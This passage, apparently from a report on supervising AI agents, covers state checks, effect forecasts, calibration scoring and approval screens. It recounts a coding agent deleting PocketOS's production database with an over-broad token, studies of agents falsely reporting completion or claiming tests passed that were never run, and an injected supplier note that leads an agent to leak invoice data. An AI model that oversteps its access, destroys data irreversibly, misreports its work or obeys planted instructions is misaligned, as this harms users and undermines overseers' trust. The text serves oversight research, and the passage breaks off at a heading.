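A mistake about what an action affects can be far more serious. In a case that the AI Incident Database dates to 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Production is the live system that customers use. The agent had been working on a task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for trying out changes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 in *An AI Agent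 Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

According to Railway, the company that hosted the database, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a command that deleted a storage volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The command identified the volume only by a string of characters, so nothing in it showed that the volume held production data. The token also gave access to everything in the account, far more than the work required. An agent working on a staging task could therefore reach production without any warning.

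Crane then asked the agent for an explanation. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not verified this, according to the part of its answer reproduced in robotcentral's *AI agent goes rogue*. Gizmodo also quotes it as saying that it wanted to fix a credential mismatch and had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes behave across environments. This explanation, like the one from the agent that cleared Summer Yue's inbox, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such statements from patterns in its training data and from the conversation. The explanation does fit the action, since deleting a production volume makes no sense as a step in a staging task.

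As a state check before the deletion, the supervisor could have asked, "Which environments use this volume, and what is stored on it?" Railway's records would have shown the correct answer, whether the agent had mistaken a production volume for a staging one or misunderstood how volumes are shared. The supervisor could also have asked what the agent's credentials gave it access to.

Outside evidence can also mislead. After the deletion, the backups looked unavailable in Railway's interface, so anyone checking it would have concluded that they were gone, but Railway later recovered all the data. A false log entry can mislead a supervisor in the same way. Railway (2026) has since changed the command so that users can undo a deletion for 48 hours, which protects them even when nobody checks.

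### Progress reports scored against the environment

How accurate are agents' reports in ordinary use? Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested this on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. They left the tasks and tools alone but told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

- **NEEDS_INFO:** the agent is still gathering information.
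- **READY:** the agent is about to act, and nothing has changed yet.
- **POST_OBS:** something has changed, but the task is unfinished.
- **COMPLETED:** nothing remains to be done.

A program found the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh environment and reading the environment's state. The state was the same in both stages before an action, so the program accepted either tag there.

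In the telephone-support tasks, four of the eleven models that attempted the full set usually omitted the tag. The table shows how often five of the others gave the correct tag.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, formatting stripped | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, formatting stripped | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
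| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 almost always reported the right stage before acting and the wrong one mid-task. In the models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong but readable tags were for a stage before the first action, and the rest marked the task as complete too early. Newer models made the opposite mistake. GPT-6 Astra was always right mid-task, but after the task was complete it reported an unfinished stage more than half the time. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern on a slightly smaller set of tasks, with 94.7% correct mid-task and 63.6% at completion.

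A wrong tag does not always mean that the model was wrong about the task. Under the strict scoring rules, GPT-6 Astra got 0% at every stage because it wrapped its replies in a data format that the scoring program rejected. Once the researchers removed the wrapping, its tags were mostly correct.

The definitions can also be read in other ways. Suppose a customer's phone has three faults and the agent has fixed one. The correct tag is POST_OBS, but an agent thinking about the next repair might reasonably choose READY. This could help explain why the runs that got every mid-task tag wrong were concentrated in tasks with several faults. In one run, GPT-5.5 tagged both mid-task checkpoints READY and still completed the task.

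Something similar may explain GPT-6 Astra's errors at the end. In tasks that required handing the customer over to a human, it had 18 opportunities to report completion after the handover and never did. In the other tasks, it had 42 opportunities to report completion before the customer said something like "thanks" or "fixed", and it never did then either. It may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved and confirmed. The researchers identified such confirmations by keyword and do not claim to know why the model waited for them.

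A tag is of little use to the people who rely on it if the agent uses it to mean something different. A supervisor can partly avoid this problem by asking about facts instead of stages. The supervisor can check the answer to "Which invoice numbers have you archived?" against the ledger, whereas "How far along are you?" lets the agent decide what counts as progress.

### A controlled test and some failed remedies

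The benchmark could test reports only where a conversation happened to produce them, so Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios in scheduling and customer support. Each scenario stops at five fixed points. At four, the model should give a report, and at the fifth it should call a tool without reporting. In one example, the user asks an agent to move a meeting and notify the participants. After moving the meeting, the agent should report that the task is unfinished. It can fail by calling the next tool without reporting, omitting the report, getting the format wrong or naming the wrong stage.

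Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except GPT-5.5, reported significantly better at the end than earlier, by 29 to 89 percentage points. But most failures were missing reports or tool calls in place of reports. Reports of the wrong stage accounted for at most 13.6 percentage points at the checkpoint just after an action and less than 2 points at the others. So the false reports that dominated mid-task errors on τ²-bench were a minor problem on StageIF, where a low score mostly reflects agents that keep working when they should stop and report.

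One attempted remedy, stating the true stage in the model's context, closed no more than about a sixth of the gap between earlier and final reports in any of the six models, even at the favourable end of the margin of error. Since these models had been told the stage, a lack of knowledge cannot explain most of their failures. Replacing the four tags with a constant one did not generally help either. A reminder placed just before the reply raised correct behaviour by at most 9.3 points, and turning on extended reasoning changed the kinds of failure without removing them. Models did far better on the simpler task of adding a marker only to their final reply, succeeding 99.0% of the time.

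When the researchers removed a tool that the remaining step required and assigned that step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to being finished. The result does not show which change mattered more. An accounts manager could face a similar case if an agent archives the invoices, loses access to email before sending finance the totals, and reports that everything is done. The manager can check by asking whether finance has the totals and then looking for the email.

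These errors affect harnesses as well as supervisors. In 13 of 17 widely used agent frameworks that Wang and colleagues examined, the harness decides whether to continue based on a signal the model generates, such as a completion marker or a reply without a tool call. They conclude that a harness should not rely on self-reports alone to control a task, and should check them against independent records of the task's state where these exist. In a further trial, agents that had to emit stage markers had a task completion rate 13 percentage points lower than agents whose harness watched only for tool calls. The two groups also received different instructions, so the marker requirement may not fully explain the difference. But 22.7% of the runs with markers ended because a marker was missing, so relying on markers looks like a poor design.

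### What coding agents leave out or misstate

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a summary, and many supervisors read nothing else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the action logs of real coding sessions, using the public collection behind *SWE-chat*, which contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

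Many of these omissions are unavoidable. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical summary made four claims, and readers don't want a summary as long as the log. But they can't tell from the summary what is missing. The share left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete summary is only a weak sign that the code has problems.

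The log can also contradict claims in the summary. One agent wrote "All tests pass", but its log showed that it had only searched through the test files, not run the tests. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no such command. The researchers read 99 claims that simple rules could not match to an action and found no supporting action for 63. These were the harder claims to match, so the proportion does not apply to summaries in general. They also tried using a language model as the judge, but it was too lenient towards the agents to be reliable.

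A supervisor who approved a plan should be especially careful with a summary that matches it, because the agent may have done something else. The further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their summaries resembled the plan instead of their actions. The measure is coarse, since it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing.

Tang and colleagues found that developers complained less often overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of their complaints involved agents' inaccurate self-reports. In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit constraint, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not. Agents corrected the problem without prompting in only 2.99% of the episodes with a visible resolution.

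An accurate summary may still be impossible to check. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models working for a scripted requester on research and business projects. A language model standing in for the requester judged 54% of the 480 replies unusable. Most of these relied on things the requester had never seen, such as labels the agent had invented for its own files. The unusable share rose to 70% when the agent had done three or more rounds of tool use before replying.

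Listing what the agent's reply must contain cut the failure rate from 52% to 43%, and the number of factual errors and omissions from 1.41 to 1.07 per reply. Telling the agent that its reader had not seen the work made no clear difference. The required contents were a direct answer, what the agent had done, the result, the next step, where to find the evidence and a definition of every unfamiliar name. A supervisor can use the same list for a state check, and the request for evidence is the most useful part. "I archived 212 invoices, listed in this file" is much easier to verify than "The archive is up to date."

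A supervisor can quickly find the omissions that matter most by searching the log for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, only 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for such commands. That is about one action for every five sessions, few enough for a supervisor to read them all.

### Giving the agent an accurate record

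One possible remedy for agents that lose track of their work is to show them a correct list of what they have done. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested this with a simulated purchasing project. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one midway and sometimes mentioned a finished step again without asking the agent to repeat it. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out every required step exactly once and no others.

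The researchers compared four arrangements. In the first, the agent had only the conversation. In the second, it also saw an accurate checklist on every turn. In the third, it received an instruction such as "already done". In the fourth, software refused actions that conflicted with the record. The table shows the share of successful runs on ten-step projects.

| Model | Conversation only | Checklist | Instruction | Refusal by software |
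|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25% | 32% | 68% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |

The checklist helped only a little. The agents' most common error was repeating finished steps, often while the checklist marked them as done. In one run, the agent noted that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then did it again, apparently because it treated the new mention of the step as a new order. An agent can therefore answer a state check correctly and still act as though its answer were false.

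Stronger models may need less help. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in all 32 of its runs from the conversation alone when the instructions said that each step should happen only once, and in 16 without that rule. Its main difficulty seems to have been the missing rule, which a better record of completed steps would not have supplied.

The experiment also shows how to record completed work without trusting the agent's word. A step counted as done only when the agent produced a receipt combining a code for the step with a number issued for that request, so neither a claim of completion nor an old receipt was enough. In the invoice case, the ledger could issue a batch number whenever it archived invoices, and the manager could look up the number the agent quoted.

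Letting software refuse an agent's actions has its own risks. When Zhang and colleagues introduced errors into the record, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of fewer than one error per run, and to 41% with about two. In 70 of 86 cases where the software refused an action by Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's message also falsely implied that the work had been done. This happened in none of 89 cases when the software reported the refusal in the same turn. A harness should therefore notify both the agent and the supervisor as soon as it blocks an action.

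### A correct account of the wrong task

A state check cannot detect that an agent did the wrong task if the agent reports its work accurately. Suppose the agent knows it is in the live ledger and reports that it has archived all 212 invoices for last quarter and emailed the totals to finance. The log shows 212 archive commands, the ledger shows that the invoices have moved, and finance has the email. The agent's answers all match this evidence, but it archived the invoices for July to September, and the manager meant August to October.

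Wang and colleagues could check whether tasks reported as complete really were, because the benchmark's designers had specified in advance what each finished task should look like. Offices rarely have such descriptions. The manager can write one by listing the invoices that should be in the archive, and would then find the mistake by comparing that list with the ledger. If the list comes from the agent's own search, it will contain the same wrong dates, and the manager won't find the mistake by comparing them. As with a restatement of the task, asking the agent to include the dates in its report at least lets the manager see the mistake.

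## Prediction checks: asking what will happen before it happens

A prediction check happens before the agent acts, whereas a state check may come after the agent has already broken customers' links. The supervisor can ask for a success forecast ("How likely are you to complete this?") or an effect forecast ("What will change if you do this?").

Effect forecasts are much better than confidence estimates at revealing misunderstandings. The agent in the invoice case might be 95% sure that it can archive last quarter's invoices, and reasonably so, because archiving is easy. But it would give the same figure whether it thought the quarter started in July or in August, so the figure doesn't reduce the risk that it has the wrong dates. In an effect forecast, the agent predicts something specific, such as how many invoices it will archive or what a customer will see, and a trial run can show that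 the prediction is wrong.

### 412 invoices or 4,120

Suppose the accounts manager also wants to archive the paid invoices from the first half of the fiscal year, February to July. The check could go like this:

1. The agent writes down how many invoices it expects to archive and where the number comes from. It adds up the monthly sales reports and forecasts 412.
2. The harness runs the archive command in a trial mode that lists the invoices without moving them. The list has 4,120 entries.
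3. The manager asks the agent to explain the difference. The agent finds that its filter selects everything paid before 1 August, with no start date. It had assumed that the ledger held only the current fiscal year, but the ledger goes back five years.
4. The agent corrects the filter, and the harness repeats the trial run.

A success forecast would have missed this mistake, because archiving 4,120 invoices is no harder than archiving 412.

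The agent has to make its forecast before it sees the list. Otherwise it might report 4,120, and the manager might not realise that anything was wrong. The agent also has to base the forecast on something other than its own filter, because counting the invoices the filter selected would have given the same number as the trial run. A mismatch gives the manager a reason to stop and check, though it does not prove that the agent has misunderstood something, since the sales reports could be incomplete.

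Like a state check, comparing the forecast with the trial run would not reveal the wrong quarter in the original task, because both would cover July to September.

### When a wrong belief predicts the right result

A trial run can only distinguish between beliefs that predict different results. Suppose the agent forecasts that 212 invoices will move to the archive, and the trial run lists 212. The agent would have made the same forecast whether its belief about customers' links was right or wrong, so the match doesn't test that belief.

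To test that belief, the manager can ask what customers will see when they open the link to an archived invoice. The agent says they will see the invoice. The manager then creates a dummy invoice, has the agent archive it, and opens the link. The link leads to an error page, so the agent was wrong, but no customer has lost anything.

Some differences appear only later. *Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a sun to a digital landscape. The picture looks the same whether the artist paints the sun on the background or on a separate layer, but moving a sun painted on the background means repainting part of the landscape.

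Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, built 800 pairs of test cases in real Android apps. The two cases in a pair have the same screen and next action, but different outcomes because of something the screen does not show. For example, the same "paste" action produces different text depending on what the user copied earlier. A model that sees only the screen and the action has to make the same prediction in both cases, so it must get at least one wrong. It could still pass a test that included only one case from each pair.

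### Scoring success forecasts

Success forecasts can still help a supervisor decide whether to delegate a job and how closely to check it. Researchers score them in three ways.

Calibration is the match between forecasts and results. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at 80% of the jobs to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Expected calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed success rates across groups of similar forecasts.

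Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The Brier score reflects both. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the forecast and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected score is

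*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so an agent gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

Suppose an agent attempts ten jobs, five easy and five hard, and succeeds at three of the easy ones. The table compares four ways it could have forecast the results.

| Forecast for easy jobs | Forecast for hard jobs | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
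|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 60% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The second set of forecasts is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the supervisor choose which jobs to delegate. The third is very overconfident and has the worst Brier score, but it ranks the jobs as well as the fourth. A supervisor who knows the agent's record could correct for the overconfidence and use the ranking.

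### How well agents forecast success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested forecasts on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent did the work, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent made forecasts before the work, when it could read the project but not run any code, and afterwards, when it reviewed the finished change.

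| Model | Actual success | Average forecast before | Average forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterward, even though the forecaster had less information. No single difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, the forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the finished code, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the code failed. The forecaster's reason would have been more useful to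 a supervisor than either number, because the supervisor could have supplied the name.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error for every model, for example from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex. For that model, the instruction lowered forecasts for successes and failures about equally, so it didn't help tell them apart. Even with the instruction, the Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Always forecasting each model's actual success rate would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. A supervisor with a record of similar jobs would therefore have done better to use the average success rate than to ask these models, though newer models may forecast better.

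Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their own success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

A second experiment tested how models act on their forecasts. Each model received nine job offers in a row, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every job would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the feasible ones would earn 50 cents per offer. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so they accepted too many jobs. The value-of-information rule has the same problem when it is applied to a bad estimate.

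Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The improvement came mostly from accepting fewer jobs, and the models barely improved at recognising which ones they could do.

In the third experiment, models forecast their success after every tool call on 499 longer programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. By contrast, Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex usually fell as the work progressed, though about equally for successes and failures. The two studies used different models, and in one the agent judged its own work while in the other a separate agent did. A supervisor shouldn't read much into a change in confidence during a job.

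### Training agents to forecast failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step the chance that its current attempt at a simulated household task would succeed. After each attempt, the training system rewarded each forecast by one minus its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Four versions of the reward added different terms to keep forecasts spread out or to balance successes and failures.

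Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this came from learning that success was rare. The average forecast dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. (The share of successful attempts was higher, about 20%, because failed attempts took more steps.)

The trained agents' forecasts also distinguished successful attempts from failed ones better. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training. The agents' task success rate barely changed.

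The agents had learned to recognise which tasks they would probably fail, but had not clearly improved at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second environment, a text game, they improved somewhat at this in the early steps. An agent may read the same instruction correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, and a forecast that reflects only the task's difficulty would not distinguish the two.

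### Trial runs, previews and simulated screens

The best way to test an effect forecast is usually a trial run, in which the real software processes the real request without making a lasting change. Some commands have a mode that only lists what they would do. A database can often make a change, count the affected records and then cancel the change. If neither option exists, the agent can work on a copy.

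A preview shows a proposed change before it takes effect, for example as a draft email or a comparison of two versions of a file. Some previews come from a trial run, while others only display what the agent intends. A draft email shows the wording and listed recipients, but not what happens when the email arrives.

If a trial run would be slow or risky, another model can simulate the result. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where undo is limited and a mistake can damage a file. Their "world model" predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It first describes in words what the action will change, then edits an image of the current screen to match. The agent can compare the simulated results of several actions before choosing one.

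A simulated screen is a forecast, so it is weaker evidence than a trial run. Guan and colleagues tested whether an agent would choose the same next action from the simulator's description of a screen as from the real screen. The choices matched about 56% of the time with one agent model and 47% with another. If the agent and the simulator run on the same model, they may also share a misunderstanding, such as wrongly predicting that customers' links will keep working.

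### Using predicted consequences to block actions

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how simulated outcomes can also drive an automatic safeguard. A language model predicts the immediate and longer-term consequences of each action and compares them with written policies. If it predicts a violation, the system holds the action back, explains the risk and asks the agent to revise its plan. The longer-term prediction is meant to catch actions that look harmless at first. For example, an agent might upgrade the whole computer's copy of Python, which would get one project running but break other programs.

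The table shows results for a GPT-4o agent on two sets of safety tests. HarmonyGuard is a safeguard that evaluates actions without predicting their later consequences.

| Safeguard | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: succeeded | WASP: complied | WASP: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Policies shown to the agent | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
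| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but prediction may not be the main reason, because the system also gives the agent advice and has it rewrite its plan. All the WASP tests involve malicious instructions planted in web pages. The SafePred paper classes these instructions as an immediate risk, so the large gains on WASP are poor evidence that long-range prediction helps. Like the coded tests of an agent's actions, SafePred can also miss a rule that nobody has written down.

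### What an accurate view of the future adds

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a perfect simulation would help. At each step of a desktop task, the agent proposed three actions, and a judge running on the same model chose one. In some runs, the judge also saw real screenshots of what would follow each action. The researchers got these by carrying out each action on a virtual machine and then restoring the machine to its earlier state.

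When the agent and the judge had a tutorial for the task, the simulated screenshots made almost no difference. With Qwen3.8-27B and up to 50 steps per task, the success rate was 71.0% without them and between 70.1% and 72.3% with them, depending on how many steps ahead they showed. Without tutorials, simulating two steps ahead raised success slightly with another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, from 47.4% to 50.6%. A tutorial already explains much of what each action will do, so a simulation probably adds less.

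The researchers then used a language model to classify 2,116 runs that failed despite the real screenshots. The most common reason was that the agent misjudged whether the task was finished. The judge could choose to stop too early even when it saw correctly what would happen next. Similarly, an agent that is wrong about what its supervisor wants could approve an accurate preview of the wrong result, so someone who knows the intended result has to look at the preview too.

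Other work suggests that simulation adds less than it seems to. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, trained a model to score actions without simulating any screens. It raised success on Android tasks by 5.8 to 16.4 percentage points and outperformed look-ahead with a world model. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents tended not to use a simulator even when it would have helped, and sometimes overrode its forecasts with their own overconfident reasoning. A supervisor who wants a trial run should therefore require one instead of leaving the choice to the agent.

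These experiments measure whether simulation helps an agent complete tasks, most of which allow it to recover from a mistake. They do not test simulation before irreversible actions, where it is most valuable. A simulation that changes the agent's action only once in a hundred jobs may still be worthwhile if that change prevents the deletion of a live database.

### Emails, payments and other people's systems

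Trial runs are least available for actions that affect people or systems outside the supervisor's control. The agent can't send an email provisionally, and sending it to a test address won't show that an address on the real list forwards to a customer. A payment service may offer a test mode, but a successful test does not guarantee that the real bank will accept the payment or that the account will still hold enough money. A supplier may not offer a copy of its system for the agent to practise on before it changes a real record.

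A trial run can also give the wrong answer. The test copy of the ledger may have no connection to the customer website, so archiving an invoice there would not break any links. It may also lack invoices that colleagues have entered since the last refresh. Sometimes the trial has real effects, for example if the test copy still uses the live email server and notifies customers that their invoices have moved. Before relying on a trial run, the supervisor needs to know which connections it leaves out and which it keeps.

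For these actions, a preview and a request for approval may be the best available check. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that almost all participants were dissatisfied when the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. Participants who did not want interruptions during a file search still wanted to approve emails. The study recommends previews for irreversible or externally visible actions, but notes that previewing every step may be infeasible when later steps depend on earlier results.

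### Whether previews help people see a consequence

A preview of a single action can hide how that action fits into the whole job. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the report would break the user's rule.

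The researchers tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and showed their combined consequence, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It did not show whether this broke a rule.

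| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further: after adjustment, it led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Unsafe requests are likely to be much rarer in an office than in the experiment, and people who almost always see safe requests may pay less attention.

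The consequence statements in the user study were correct by design. In a separate test, the software meant to produce them detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If the software missed a violation, supervisors would see no warning about it, and a confident but incomplete statement might reassure them.

Sun and colleagues studied previews for people doing a task themselves, so their results apply only indirectly to supervising an agent. Twenty-four participants each did three tasks (digital painting, a video game and cocktail-making), with a different kind of guidance for each. In the painting task, those who saw previews of consequences completed 82.7% of steps without a recorded error, compared with 47.1% for those who had only basic guidance. Each of these groups had just eight people, and the researchers found no significant difference when they combined all three tasks.

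In interviews, some participants said they had overlooked the previews or had not seen how the previews related to what they were doing. Sun and colleagues recommend putting a short statement of an action's consequence beside the action. For the accounts manager, "Customers will no longer be able to open these 212 invoices" next to the approval button would probably be more useful than a picture of the ledger after archiving. However, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that displaying the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

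## Whether supervisors notice the errors that feedback reveals

A check prevents a mistake only if the supervisor reads the answer, sees that it is wrong and acts on it. The accounts manager might have the agent's trace open, showing a date filter from 1 July to 30 September, and still approve the archive because everything else looks fine. In recent experiments on finished agent work, people missed between about a third and 70% of the errors, depending on the kind of error and how the work was presented.

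### Reading a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and edits files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, watch its browser and read its trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer.

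In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Noticing a problem was not enough to solve it, so the ten wrong answers reflect the agent's limits as well as the participants' attention.

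Careful reading does not help if the trace is false. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes, and the agent's trace listed all three items as added. The participant read the trace and believed it, but the browser showed only two items in the basket.

Participants also complained that the trace was long and repetitive, particularly when they returned to it after doing something else. Most said they would want to do other things while the agent worked, because it was slow.

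### A reasonable-looking process

The researchers then tested three shorter presentations by showing participants a finished task with the agent's answer and asking them to decide whether the answer was correct. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A cited summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked each as met or not, and then listed the agent's assumptions.

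| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Summary with citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, so the best and worst presentations differ by only six judgments. Each presentation also had its own tasks, some of which may have been easier. The participants' explanations are stronger evidence than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process seemed sensible, as in "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Others accepted an answer because it came with evidence, without checking whether the evidence supported it.

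A sensible process is weak evidence that the agent has understood the task. In the invoice case, the main steps would look equally good whichever quarter the agent used. A stated assumption, such as "last quarter means July to September", gives the manager a specific claim to reject if it is wrong.

Participants found the specification disconnected from the work, and they went back to the full trace more often when using the specification than with the other two presentations. Eight of them ranked all the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, and the full trace came first on average. People may value detail even though they struggle to find errors in it.

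### Faster checking with more confidence

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

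*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>2</sub>) / *s*

Here *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the averages with the new design and the ordinary trace, and *s* is the standard deviation within the two sets of results. *J* is a correction slightly below 1, used because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the ordinary trace. The 41-second difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which gives *g* = −0.65 after the correction.

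Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the new design and 73% with the ordinary trace (*g* = 0.18), a difference of two judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each design. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. But when participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace (*g* = 0.85).

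The sample is small, so the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the time saved runs from below −1.3 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. With 24 wrong answers per design, chance could easily move the share that people catch by 20 percentage points or more, so the study can't rule out an effect of the new design on accuracy. It does show that people can feel surer without finding more errors, which is a reason not to judge an interface by its users' confidence.

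The green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark. In the invoice case, a check mark beside "Invoices are from last quarter" would make the agent's misunderstanding look like a verified fact.

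### Checks that could not reveal the error

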